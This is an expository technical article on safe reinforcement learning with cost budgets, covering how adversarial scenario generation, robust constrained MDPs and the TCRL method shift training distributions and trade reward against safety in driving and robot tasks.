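# Adversarial scenario generation and environment design for training reinforcement-learning policies with cost budgets

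## Cost budgets, scenario distributions and who chooses the training episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator or in the world and receives a numerical reward after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run, such as a drive through a junction or a robot's attempt to reach a goal. Safe reinforcement learning also tracks a cost, which counts events the designers want to avoid, such as collisions or time steps spent above a speed limit. The cost budget is the highest average cost per episode that the designers will accept.

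That average depends on what happens in the episodes. The same self-driving software has a much higher average cost if another driver swerves in front of the car every other trip than if this happens once in fifty trips. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous moments, so many researchers let a scenario adversary choose the training episodes. The adversary is a learned or search-based process that picks situations the current policy handles badly. The effect on the budget is disputed. The resulting policy may keep its average cost within the limit in the situations it will really meet, or it may become so cautious that it gives up useful performance for more safety than the budget requires.

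### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem that asks for the highest reward subject to a limit on expected cumulative cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, build it from eight ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, a nonnegative cost function $c$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, a maximum episode length $H$, and the budget $d$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is

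$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced one of the standard algorithms, describes the problem in an equivalent way. The limit restricts the set of all policies to the feasible ones, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

In the simulated robot tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget $d$ is 25. For example, a running robot adds one unit of cost for every step above a speed threshold. The budget limits only the average total cost per episode. They give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

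Many papers also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Tetteh and Fleming's implementations train on discounted costs but report undiscounted totals, so training and evaluation can measure slightly different things even when the scenarios are the same.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) takes the expectation in $J_C$ over trajectories generated by the start-state distribution $\rho_0$, the transition rule $P$ and the policy, so $J_C$ depends on all three. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) observes that most CMDP work fixes a single start state or a distribution over start states. It instead requires the cost limit to hold from every start state. Whether a policy meets this stricter requirement no longer depends on $\rho_0$,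 but it still depends on $P$.

### The deployment mix and the training mix

A car does not drive in one environment. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the CMDP to a family of environments, each with a context $x$ that fixes its transition rule, reward, cost and starting states. The driving literature speaks of a scenario, meaning one setting of everything in an episode that something other than the policy fixes or controls. Let $p$ be the deployment mix, the probability distribution over scenarios that the policy will meet in use, and let $V_r^\pi(x)$ and $V_c^\pi(x)$ be the policy's expected reward and cost in scenario $x$. The contextual problem is

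$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_r^\pi(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_c^\pi(x)\big] \le d .$$

With a handful of scenario classes, the constraint is a weighted sum, $\sum_x p(x)\,V_c^\pi(x) \le d$. The policy determines the expected cost $V_c^\pi(x)$ in each class $x$ but not the weight $p(x)$, which is how often that class occurs in the world. A claim that a policy meets its budget $d$ is therefore incomplete without $p$.

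Koprulu and colleagues let the policy observe $x$, which is reasonable when $x$ is the position of a goal in a maze but less so in traffic. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a car has no access to other road users' intentions and has to infer them from partial observations. Its policy must therefore be somewhat careful in every scenario that starts out looking like a dangerous one, even if it turns out to be harmless, which ties the policy's reward in harmless traffic to its cost in hazardous traffic.

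Training episodes also come from a distribution, the training mix $q$. The default assumption is that $q$ and $p$ are the same. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes standard practice as deploying an agent on the tasks it trained on and expecting the training constraints to hold there. Curriculum learning, which orders training tasks to speed up learning, deliberately makes $q$ differ from $p$. In *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training distribution changes from step to step, while the final policy is judged on a fixed target distribution. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), a paper on training strategies for driving, treats replay of ordinary traffic, curricula and adversarial training as one learning procedure with different ways of constructing $q$.

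Once $q$ departs from $p$, a training run that applies the budget to its own episodes enforces $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[V_c^\pi(x)] \le d$. The threshold $d$ is unchanged, but the constraint can be stricter or looser than the designers intended. Koprulu and colleagues' measure of safety during training illustrates the looser case. It adds up the amount by which expected cost exceeds the threshold, with the expectation taken under the curriculum's current distribution. A curriculum that opens with harmless tasks will therefore score well from the start. This suits their purpose of limiting damage while the agent learns, but a good early score doesn't show what the cost would be on the target distribution. An adversary pushes $q$ the other way, towards scenarios where the policy does badly.

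### How the budget enters the updates

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe them as a popular baseline because they are simple and work well. The policy maximises, and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ minimises,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

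and after each round of training the algorithm sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the latest training episodes. The weight on cost rises while the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the update as a bare addition. The floor at zero, which Moeini and colleagues include in a variant for several episodes, prevents the penalty from turning into a bonus for incurring cost. The multiplier can overshoot and oscillate even on a fixed task, as Stooke and colleagues found, and a changing set of scenarios gives it a moving quantity to follow.

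The estimate $\hat J_C$ is computed from training episodes, so it estimates cost under $q$, and $p$ does not appear in the update. If an adversary chooses the episodes, the algorithm will raise $\lambda$ until the policy meets the budget on the adversary's scenarios or training stops.

A policy can exceed its cost budget even without an adversary. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard constrained algorithms on a navigation task in which each episode has a new layout of hazards and the budget is 25. Three of the algorithms reached returns of about 25, but their mean costs were between 47 and 52, roughly twice the budget. The algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9. These figures come from three training runs per algorithm, with 100 test episodes each, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, missed budgets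 and very low returns can both occur on ordinary episodes, so showing that an adversary causes either one requires a comparison run without the adversary.

### What a scenario adversary controls

*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides a driving scenario into the static environment (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the initial conditions and properties of the moving objects, and the behaviour of those objects over time. An adversary may control any of these. In the survey's formulation, the adversary tunes the parameters of a distribution over scenarios to maximise the expected value of a risk measure when the driving system runs in scenarios drawn from that distribution. The risk measure might be the collision rate, or it might be based on time-to-collision (the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing),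 which registers near misses as well as crashes.

The behaviour of other road users belongs on the list because most policies are trained with single-agent methods, which, in Rahmani and colleagues' taxonomy, treat other agents as part of the environment. For the policy, an aggressive driver is a condition of the episode, just as a wet road is. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) varies this condition with a generator that takes a recorded traffic scene and gives the most relevant nearby vehicles new, aggressive trajectories intended to lower the current policy's expected return.

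Outside driving, the same idea is called unsupervised environment design (UED). A teacher sets free parameters to pick environments according to the student's current performance. In *COvolve* (2026), which evolves policies and environments against each other, these parameters might be the number and position of obstacles or the size of a grid. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), each setting of the parameters fixes a transition rule, a reward function and a start-state distribution. Since $J_C$ depends on the transition rule and the start-state distribution, a teacher that changes them can change a policy's expected cost. The teacher need not be adversarial. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that a teacher with a constant objective, which favours no environment over another, reduces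 to random sampling, known in robotics as domain randomisation.

When an adversary acts and how often it updates both affect how far $q$ can drift. The curriculum methods that Koprulu and colleagues review set the configuration before the episode and don't intervene during it, whereas an adversary that steers another car can respond to each of the policy's actions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes the usual shortcut in driving research as generating hard scenarios from fixed rules and training against that static set. Its own method, ADV-0, trains the adversary and the policy together, so the mix of scenarios keeps changing as the policy improves.

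### Why anyone uses one

Dangerous events are rare in ordinary data, so a policy learns little from them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that safety-critical perception data are often imbalanced by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing techniques handle ratios below about a thousand to one. They add that demonstrating a vehicle's safety in natural traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. The shortage gets worse as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

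They also prove a result about the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, which a training algorithm estimates from a batch of data. Suppose that critical events make up a fraction $10^{-r}$ of the data, that all other data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared gradient has the same average during critical events as in the rest of the data. Then the ordinary estimate has at least $10^{r}$ times the variance of an estimate that keeps only the critical samples. For an event that occurs once in a thousand episodes, the variance is at least a thousand times as large.

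The theorem is not enough to justify using an adversary. Liu and Feng illustrate its main condition with the task of teaching background vehicles to attack, where uneventful driving carries almost no information. A driving policy, however, earns most of its reward in uneventful driving, so for that policy the condition is plausible for the cost but false for the reward. Their improved estimate also keeps the original distribution. It discards the contributions of ordinary samples without changing how often the critical ones occur, so its mean stays the same. An adversary that draws episodes from $q$ changes the mean unless the training algorithm reweights the episodes to undo the shift.

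### An invented example

The following invented figures describe three driving policies and three classes of scenario, with a budget of $d = 0.01$. In an aggressive cut-in, another driver swerves into the lane just ahead. No policy could avoid the crash in the last class, so those scenarios are not solvable. If a cost of 1 stands for one collision, each expected cost is a collision probability.

| Policy and measure | Routine (98%) | Aggressive cut-in (1.9%) | Unavoidable collision (0.1%) | Average on the deployment mix |
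|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, cost | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01246 |
| Balanced, cost | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00486 |
| Timid, cost | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.00236 |
| Assertive, reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Balanced, reward | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.966 |
| Timid, reward | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.598 |

For the assertive policy, the cost on the mix is 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.019 × 0.50 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.01246, about a quarter over budget. Cut-ins occur in fewer than one episode in fifty but account for three quarters of that cost. The timid and balanced policies both meet the budget, and the balanced one earns 0.367 more reward, so it is the best of the three. That difference is the reward the timid policy loses to over-conservatism, because the budget does not require its lower cost. Choosing between the assertive and balanced policies at random before each episode, with suitable weights, could do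 slightly better within the budget, but the example leaves such mixtures out. The unavoidable collisions add 0.001 to every policy's cost, a tenth of the budget.

Changing the share of cut-ins changes which policies are feasible, even when the policies and the budget stay the same. With the unavoidable class fixed at 0.1% of episodes and routine driving making up the rest, the assertive policy meets the budget as long as cut-ins stay below about 1.4% of episodes, the balanced policy up to about 7%, and the timid policy up to about 42%. If other drivers cut in slightly less often, the assertive policy would be feasible and would be the right choice. If a training mix includes a cut-in in 10% of episodes and keeps $d$ at 0.01, only the timid policy meets the budget.

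The example also shows why ordinary sampling is slow. The assertive and balanced policies have the same cost in routine driving and in unavoidable collisions, so their costs differ only in the 1.9% of episodes with a cut-in. With collisions as the only cost, the assertive policy's excess over the budget would take about 8,100 ordinary episodes to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from noise. In a hundred episodes with cut-ins, the assertive policy would have about 50 collisions and the balanced one about 10, a difference that is clear without a statistical test. But those hundred episodes would not show whether either policy meets the budget on the road, because that depends on how often cut-ins happen.

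### Five views on which scenarios to train on

One view is worst-case training, in which the adversary chooses the scenario where the current policy scores lowest, as the minimax adversary in *COvolve* does, and the policy learns to do as well as it can there. A second view favours scenarios with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score, or with high learnability, where the policy succeeds only some of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability. A third view is that the adversary should choose only scenarios that are plausible, in line with Ding and colleagues' remark that risk alone is not enough, and solvable, meaning that at least one policy could avoid the failure. A fourth is that the deployment mix $p$ must stay in the training objective, so that the policy's average reward and cost under $p$ still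 count whatever the adversary adds. The last view changes the constraint to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, which Tetteh and Fleming compare with the budget.

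## The case for training against the worst case

In the invented example, whether a policy met its budget depended on how often other drivers cut in, which no designer controls. Worst-case training removes that dependence by holding the policy to the budget in its costliest scenario. If the highest expected cost over all scenarios is at most $d$, then the average cost is at most $d$ under every possible mix $p$:

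$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_c^\pi(x)\big] = \sum_x p(x)\,V_c^\pi(x) \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\,\max_{x'} V_c^\pi(x') = \max_{x'} V_c^\pi(x') \;\le\; d .$$

The first inequality replaces each scenario's cost with the largest one, and the next step uses the fact that probabilities add up to one. The proof holds for any $p$, so a designer with this guarantee needs no traffic statistics. The guarantee also holds even though an adversary has pulled the training mix away from the deployment mix.

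Conversely, a policy that meets the budget under every mix must meet it in each scenario, because a mix may consist of a single scenario. For someone who knows nothing about the deployment mix, the worst-case limit is therefore exactly as strict as necessary.

However, the proof relies on the true maximum cost. A learned adversary searches for high-cost scenarios by trial and error, so the highest cost it finds is only a lower bound on that maximum. The guarantee applies to a policy that stays within budget against its training adversary only if that adversary is close to the best possible one.

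### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which worked with simulated robots, is the usual starting point for learned adversaries in deep reinforcement learning. A policy trained in a simulator often fails elsewhere because the friction or the robot's mass is different, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. Pinto and colleagues used an idea from control theory and treated these differences as extra forces on the robot. High friction, for example, resembles a force that opposes motion at the contact points. The researchers trained a second policy, the adversary, to apply such forces where they do the most damage.

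At each time step, both policies observe the state $s_t$. The robot's policy $\mu$ picks an action $a^1_t$, the adversary $\nu$ picks a force $a^2_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The robot's policy receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum. The goal is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

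Solving for the equilibrium of this game at every iteration would take far too much computation, so the algorithm trains the robot and the adversary in turn. It freezes the adversary, collects episodes in which both act, and updates the robot's policy for a fixed number of rounds. Then it freezes the robot's policy, collects new episodes, and updates the adversary. The cycle repeats until training converges. The adversary has to keep learning because a policy trained against a fixed adversary can overfit to it.

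The adversary pushes on both feet of a two-legged walker, the single foot of a hopper, and the centre of a pole that a moving cart has to balance. On the cart task, it learned to push in the direction of travel when the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, because a push the other way would help the policy slow the cart and steady the pole.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In tests without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the baseline on the walker (5,854 versus 5,418) and on a running robot called HalfCheetah (5,444 versus 5,093). It scored slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 versus 3,614) and on a swimming robot (354 versus 358), and both methods reached the maximum of 1,000 on the pole. When they changed the robots'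 mass and the friction, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward in most combinations.

These results count against the idea that a worst-case adversary must make a policy overly conservative. They are less informative about cost budgets, because the tasks have a reward but no cost and so don't measure whether a policy gives up performance for safety.

The outcome also depends on the maximum force the experimenters allow the adversary. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary may also learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper's remedy is to use the ratio of accumulated control cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbance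 as the training objective, so that the adversary gains little from damage that requires very large disturbances.

### The robust constrained problem

Adding a budget to this picture gives the robust constrained Markov decision process, which Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, defined by combining two older models. A set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition rules, called the uncertainty set, replaces the single rule $P$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data, for instance all those within a distance $\epsilon$ of an estimate. The policy then has to solve

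$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi,P) \le d .$$

Each scenario fixes a transition rule (with differences in starting state folded into the rule), so for a set with one rule per scenario, this constraint is the premise of the proof above. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) states the same guarantee for uncertainty sets: any policy that satisfies the constraint meets the budget under every rule in $\mathcal{P}$. For reward, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that the best robust policy earns at least its worst-case value whichever admissible rule is the true one.

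The two inner problems may have different solutions, because the rule that lowers reward most need not be the rule that raises cost most. The robust reward and the robust cost may therefore evaluate the policy under different rules. Wang and colleagues show that the standard argument for Lagrangian methods then fails. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The usual proof relies on the convexity of the set of state-action frequencies that policies can produce, and Wang and colleagues construct a robust problem in which the corresponding set is not convex. They still prove that their algorithm ends at a policy within the limits, but it may not be the best such policy, and the reward and cost gradients may point in opposite directions during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024)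 instead adapts the *Constrained Policy Optimization* algorithm and bounds the worst-case violation at every training iteration.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robot tasks. Their robust agents always acted in the unmodified simulator, but at each step the simulator also computed what the next state would have been in three perturbed versions, for example with a longer or shorter pole. The learning update used the lowest estimated future reward and the highest estimated future cost among these next states, and adjusted the Lagrange multiplier according to the worst-case cost. In tests on about nine unseen perturbations per task, robust training raised one base algorithm's average return from 673 to 734 and reduced its excess over the cost limit from 0.18 to 0.10. With a second base algorithm, return rose from 599 to 752 and the excess fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

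The robust agents did better on both measures but still exceeded the budget by an average of 0.10. That is about as large as the limits Mankowitz and colleagues give for individual tasks, which are 0.1 and 0.115. On one walking task, however, cost stayed well below the limit, and they say the robust variants may find overly conservative solutions.

### When nature is worse than any real environment

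Most algorithms for these problems assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. The adversary, which this literature calls nature, can then choose the worst transition for each pair independently. In the walking task, a real robot has one torso length, but a rectangular set built from three torso lengths would let nature use a long torso in one posture and a short one in the next, whichever is worse at that moment.

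Suppose a car passes two junctions on every trip, and each near miss has a cost of 1. In the morning, commuters cause a near miss at the first junction with probability 0.008, and the second junction is clear. In the evening, the risks are reversed. The expected cost per trip is 0.008 at either time, within a budget of 0.01. A rectangular uncertainty set also allows the morning's risk at the first junction to be combined with the evening's risk at the second, which gives an expected cost of 0.016. The policy therefore fails the robust constraint, even though no trip can have both risks.

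The contamination set is a common choice that goes further. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) defines it, for a nominal rule $P^\circ$ and a radius $R$ between 0 and 1, as all rules of the form

$$(1-R)\,P^\circ_{s,a} + R\,q ,$$

where $q$ may be any distribution over next states. At every step, then, nature may with probability $R$ move the system to the state it likes least, such as the moment before a crash. If $R$ is 0.001 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, nature gets at least one such intervention in about 63% of episodes. A radius that looks negligible for a single step can easily dominate the cost of an episode.

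Researchers accept this to make computation feasible. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that the general robust problem is strongly NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solutions at any realistic size. With a rectangular set, the search for the worst rule splits into a small problem for each state and action, and standard dynamic programming works. A looser version, s-rectangularity, lets the worst-case choices for different actions in the same state depend on one another, but it still treats states separately, so it would not solve the problem of the car with two junctions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows general sets but assumes that some other procedure can compute the robust value, which is the hard part.

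A guarantee over a rectangular set still holds for the real environments inside it, but the policy gives up performance to guard against combinations that no environment contains. Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, say that the independence assumption rarely holds in practice and leads to overly conservative policies.

### TCRL: disturbances linked over time

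Real-world disturbances usually persist. Low sunlight that dazzles a car's camera in one frame will dazzle it in the next, perhaps more strongly. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) design an attack that persists in this way and train constrained policies to withstand it. The attack corrupts the policy's observations but does not change the starting states or the other agents. The results are therefore evidence about training with worst-case cost constraints, and only indirect evidence about traffic scenarios.

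The attacker adds a perturbation $p_t$ to the observed state at step $t$ and must stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true state. It may not change the perturbation abruptly either:

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t , \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\| , \qquad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

The limit $\bar\epsilon_t$ can only grow, so an attack can start weak and get stronger. In testing, the attacker picks perturbations that both lower the policy's expected reward and raise its expected cost.

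TCRL doesn't train against this attacker directly. It estimates the worst-case cost in three steps. First it computes bounds on the output of the policy network over all observations within $\epsilon$ of the true state $s$, which gives a set $\Omega(s,\pi)$ of actions that an attacker might provoke. Then it trains a second network, $\underline{Q}_c$, to satisfy

$$\underline{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)} \underline{Q}_c(s',a')\Big],$$

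which is the expected future cost if the attacker provokes the costliest available action at every later step. Finally, it applies the cost limit to this estimate in place of the ordinary expected cost. The set $\Omega$ does not depend on the previous perturbation, so the estimate allows the attacker a fresh worst choice at each step. This is the same independence that makes rectangular sets pessimistic, and the linked attacks are a special case of what it covers.

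The definition of worst-case cost takes a maximum over $\Omega$, as it should, but the formula for the training target takes a minimum, which would correspond to the least harmful action. This may be a mistake carried over from work on rewards, where the worst case is a minimum. Only the code could show whether the method actually uses the minimum.

TCRL also adds two constraints on the sequence of rewards, each with its own multiplier. One limits how strongly the rewards correlate over a window of time, and the other limits how fast the spread of their distribution changes. Both are meant to stop an attacker from using past rewards to predict later ones.

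Xu and colleagues used two simulated robots, a ball and a car, on two tasks: moving in a circle while avoiding a hazard, and running fast between safety boundaries. All the methods use the PID Lagrangian algorithm of Stooke and colleagues. One baseline has no protection, one trains with random noise on its observations, and one trains against an attacker that maximises cost. Each figure below is an average over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds.

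| Task | Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Reward, linked attack | Cost, linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Unprotected | 807.66 | 7.78 | 630.73 | 75.44 |
| Ball-Circle | Random noise | 764.18 | 1.43 | 600.31 | 72.80 |
| Ball-Circle | Max-cost attacker | 559.14 | 0.82 | 521.57 | 25.32 |
| Ball-Circle | TCRL | 669.34 | 0.00 | 709.40 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | Unprotected | 1132.48 | 4.55 | 1058.42 | 241.54 |
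| Ball-Run | Random noise | 1119.91 | 0.00 | 1044.45 | 140.37 |
| Ball-Run | Max-cost attacker | 1007.77 | 0.00 | 961.73 | 29.32 |
| Ball-Run | TCRL | 1031.59 | 0.00 | 1154.93 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | Unprotected | 174.84 | 0.18 | 151.28 | 2.72 |
| Car-Circle | Random noise | 156.29 | 0.48 | 150.39 | 38.42 |
| Car-Circle | Max-cost attacker | 153.50 | 3.70 | 115.59 | 2.80 |
| Car-Circle | TCRL | 160.51 | 0.00 | 177.19 | 2.38 |
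| Car-Run | Unprotected | 813.63 | 0.00 | 683.53 | 30.78 |
| Car-Run | Random noise | 817.78 | 0.00 | 670.37 | 34.52 |
| Car-Run | Max-cost attacker | 761.68 | 0.00 | 597.73 | 0.36 |
| Car-Run | TCRL | 759.92 | 0.00 | 899.87 | 0.18 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under the linked attack on every task. The differences are large on the two ball tasks and small on Car-Circle, where even the unprotected policy's cost is only 2.72. Removing the worst-case cost estimate raised cost under attack by between 2.37 and 26.04, so the estimate seems to matter. Removing the reward constraints lowered reward by between 51 and 155 points, and on two tasks it also reduced the cost under attack to zero.

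In undisturbed episodes, TCRL earns between 7% and 17% less reward than the unprotected policy. On the ball tasks, it gives up some of this reward in exchange for lower cost. On Car-Run, the unprotected policy already has zero cost without an attack, so the 7% loss there is useful only if an attack occurs.

TCRL earns more reward under the linked attack than without it on all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's defensive behaviour, which sacrifices reward when there is no attack. If they are right, the figures are evidence that the policy is over-conservative. On Car-Run, it earns 760 without the attack and 900 with it, at a cost of 0.18, so behaviour with the higher reward and almost no cost exists.

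TCRL incurred a higher cost under the attacker that maximises cost alone than under the linked attack, again on every task: 15.56 compared with 3.84 on Ball-Circle, and 7.58 compared with 2.38 on Car-Circle. The linked attack is therefore not the worst case for this policy, although Xu and colleagues call it that. The baseline trained against the max-cost attacker had a lower cost than TCRL under that attacker. This shows the gap in the every-mix guarantee in practice, because the highest measured cost depends on which attackers the experimenters tried. The published record is also thin, because Xu and colleagues presented the work at AAMAS 2026 as a three-page extended abstract. Its only results table matches the Ball-Circle figures under the linked attack, and the other numbers come from a longer version.

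### How much shift each policy tolerates

The three invented driving policies show what robustness is worth when the mix changes. Let cut-ins make up a share $u$ of episodes, keep unavoidable collisions at 0.1%, and let routine driving fill the rest. If a policy's cost is $c_r$ in routine episodes and $c_k$ in cut-ins, it stays within budget as long as

$$c_r\,(0.999-u) + c_k\,u + 0.001 \le d , \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u \le \frac{d - 0.001 - 0.999\,c_r}{c_k - c_r}.$$

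The balanced policy stays within budget as long as cut-ins make up no more than 0.007002 / 0.098, or about 7%, of episodes. For the timid policy, the limit is 0.008001 / 0.019, or about 42%. Cut-ins currently make up 1.9% of episodes, so they could become nearly four times as common before the balanced policy went over budget, and about 22 times as common before the timid one did.

The balanced policy earns more reward than the timid one in both routine driving and cut-ins, so it earns more whatever the mix of the two. The timid policy's only advantage is that it stays within the cost budget when the share of cut-ins is between 7% and 42%, which doesn't help someone who expects that share to stay below 7%.

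Caution helps much less if unavoidable collisions become more common. With cut-ins fixed at 1.9%, the balanced policy stays within budget until unavoidable collisions reach about 0.6% of episodes, and the timid policy until about 0.9%. No policy could stay within budget above 1%, because each such episode has a cost of 1 whatever the car does.

### No policy meets the worst-case limit

All three policies fail if the designers apply the budget of 0.01 to the worst scenario, because each has a cost of 1 in the unavoidable class. They would still fail without that class, because their worst remaining costs are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. Even the lowest, the timid policy's cost in cut-ins, is twice the budget. So none of the three policies satisfies the premise of the every-mix guarantee.

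A Lagrangian algorithm would not report this as a failure. The measured worst-case cost stays above the budget after every round, so the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising. With the unavoidable class removed and reward measured on the deployment mix, the timid policy scores higher than the balanced one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.6. Training would end with the timid policy, which still violates the limit and earns less than two-thirds of the balanced policy's reward.

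If the unavoidable class stays in, the adversary can always choose a scenario that no policy can handle, so all three policies have the same worst-case cost of 1. They then receive the same penalty, however large $\lambda$ becomes, and training gives no signal about which policy is safer. The algorithm ranks them by reward alone and picks the assertive policy, the only one that exceeds the budget on the actual mix.

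### Smaller uncertainty sets

Defenders of worst-case training reply that designers choose the uncertainty set and can keep it small. Mankowitz and colleagues selected their three perturbations by hand and note that this is common practice, since engineers often know which variations to expect. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes all the transition probabilities depend on a few underlying factors, so they no longer vary independently. For the car with two junctions, time of day would be such a factor, and the worst case would drop back from 0.016 to 0.008. Zouitine and colleagues limit how disturbances can vary over time and report a better trade-off between performance and robustness than standard robust methods.

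For scenario mixes, the natural small set applies the contamination idea to whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose that nature may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes in an estimated mix $p$ with any scenarios it likes. The worst average cost is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_c^\pi(x)\big] + \varepsilon\,\max_x V_c^\pi(x) .$$

If only solvable scenarios can be inserted, the balanced policy stays within the budget of 0.01 for any $\varepsilon$ up to about 5.4%, and the timid policy does so up to about 43%. A designer who wants protection against a 5% replacement therefore gets the balanced policy, which is guaranteed to stay within the budget on every such mix, while one who wants protection against 10% gets the timid policy.

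This answers the objection that no policy is feasible, but it gives up part of the original claim. The worst case was attractive because it didn't require anyone to estimate the deployment mix or choose $\varepsilon$, and this set requires both because it is centred on an estimated mix and $\varepsilon$ has to be chosen.

### A separate, looser limit

Designers can also keep the budget on average cost and set a second, higher limit on cost in the worst scenario. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set up a problem of this kind, in which the policy maximises its ordinary return subject to a floor on its return under the worst attack on its observations. They enforce the floor with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training, and point out that earlier methods in effect use a fixed multiplier,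 which researchers had to find by trying many values. Their experiments concern reward under attack, so they don't show how the approach would work for a safety cost.

In the driving example, the designers could require an average cost of at most 0.01 on the deployment mix and at most 0.15 in any solvable scenario. The balanced and timid policies meet both limits, and the balanced policy earns more reward. The assertive policy meets neither limit. If the second limit were 0.05, only the timid policy would qualify. A limit of 0.15 still bounds the average cost on every mix of solvable scenarios, but that bound is fifteen times the budget of 0.01.

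### Unknown deployment mixes

The last argument for worst-case training is that training for a known mix of conditions assumes knowledge that nobody has. Robots wear out, sensors lose calibration, and simulators contain errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that crashes when its battery runs out because the real environment differs from the one it trained in. Traffic also changes, and other drivers may learn to cut in more often in front of a car that always yields.

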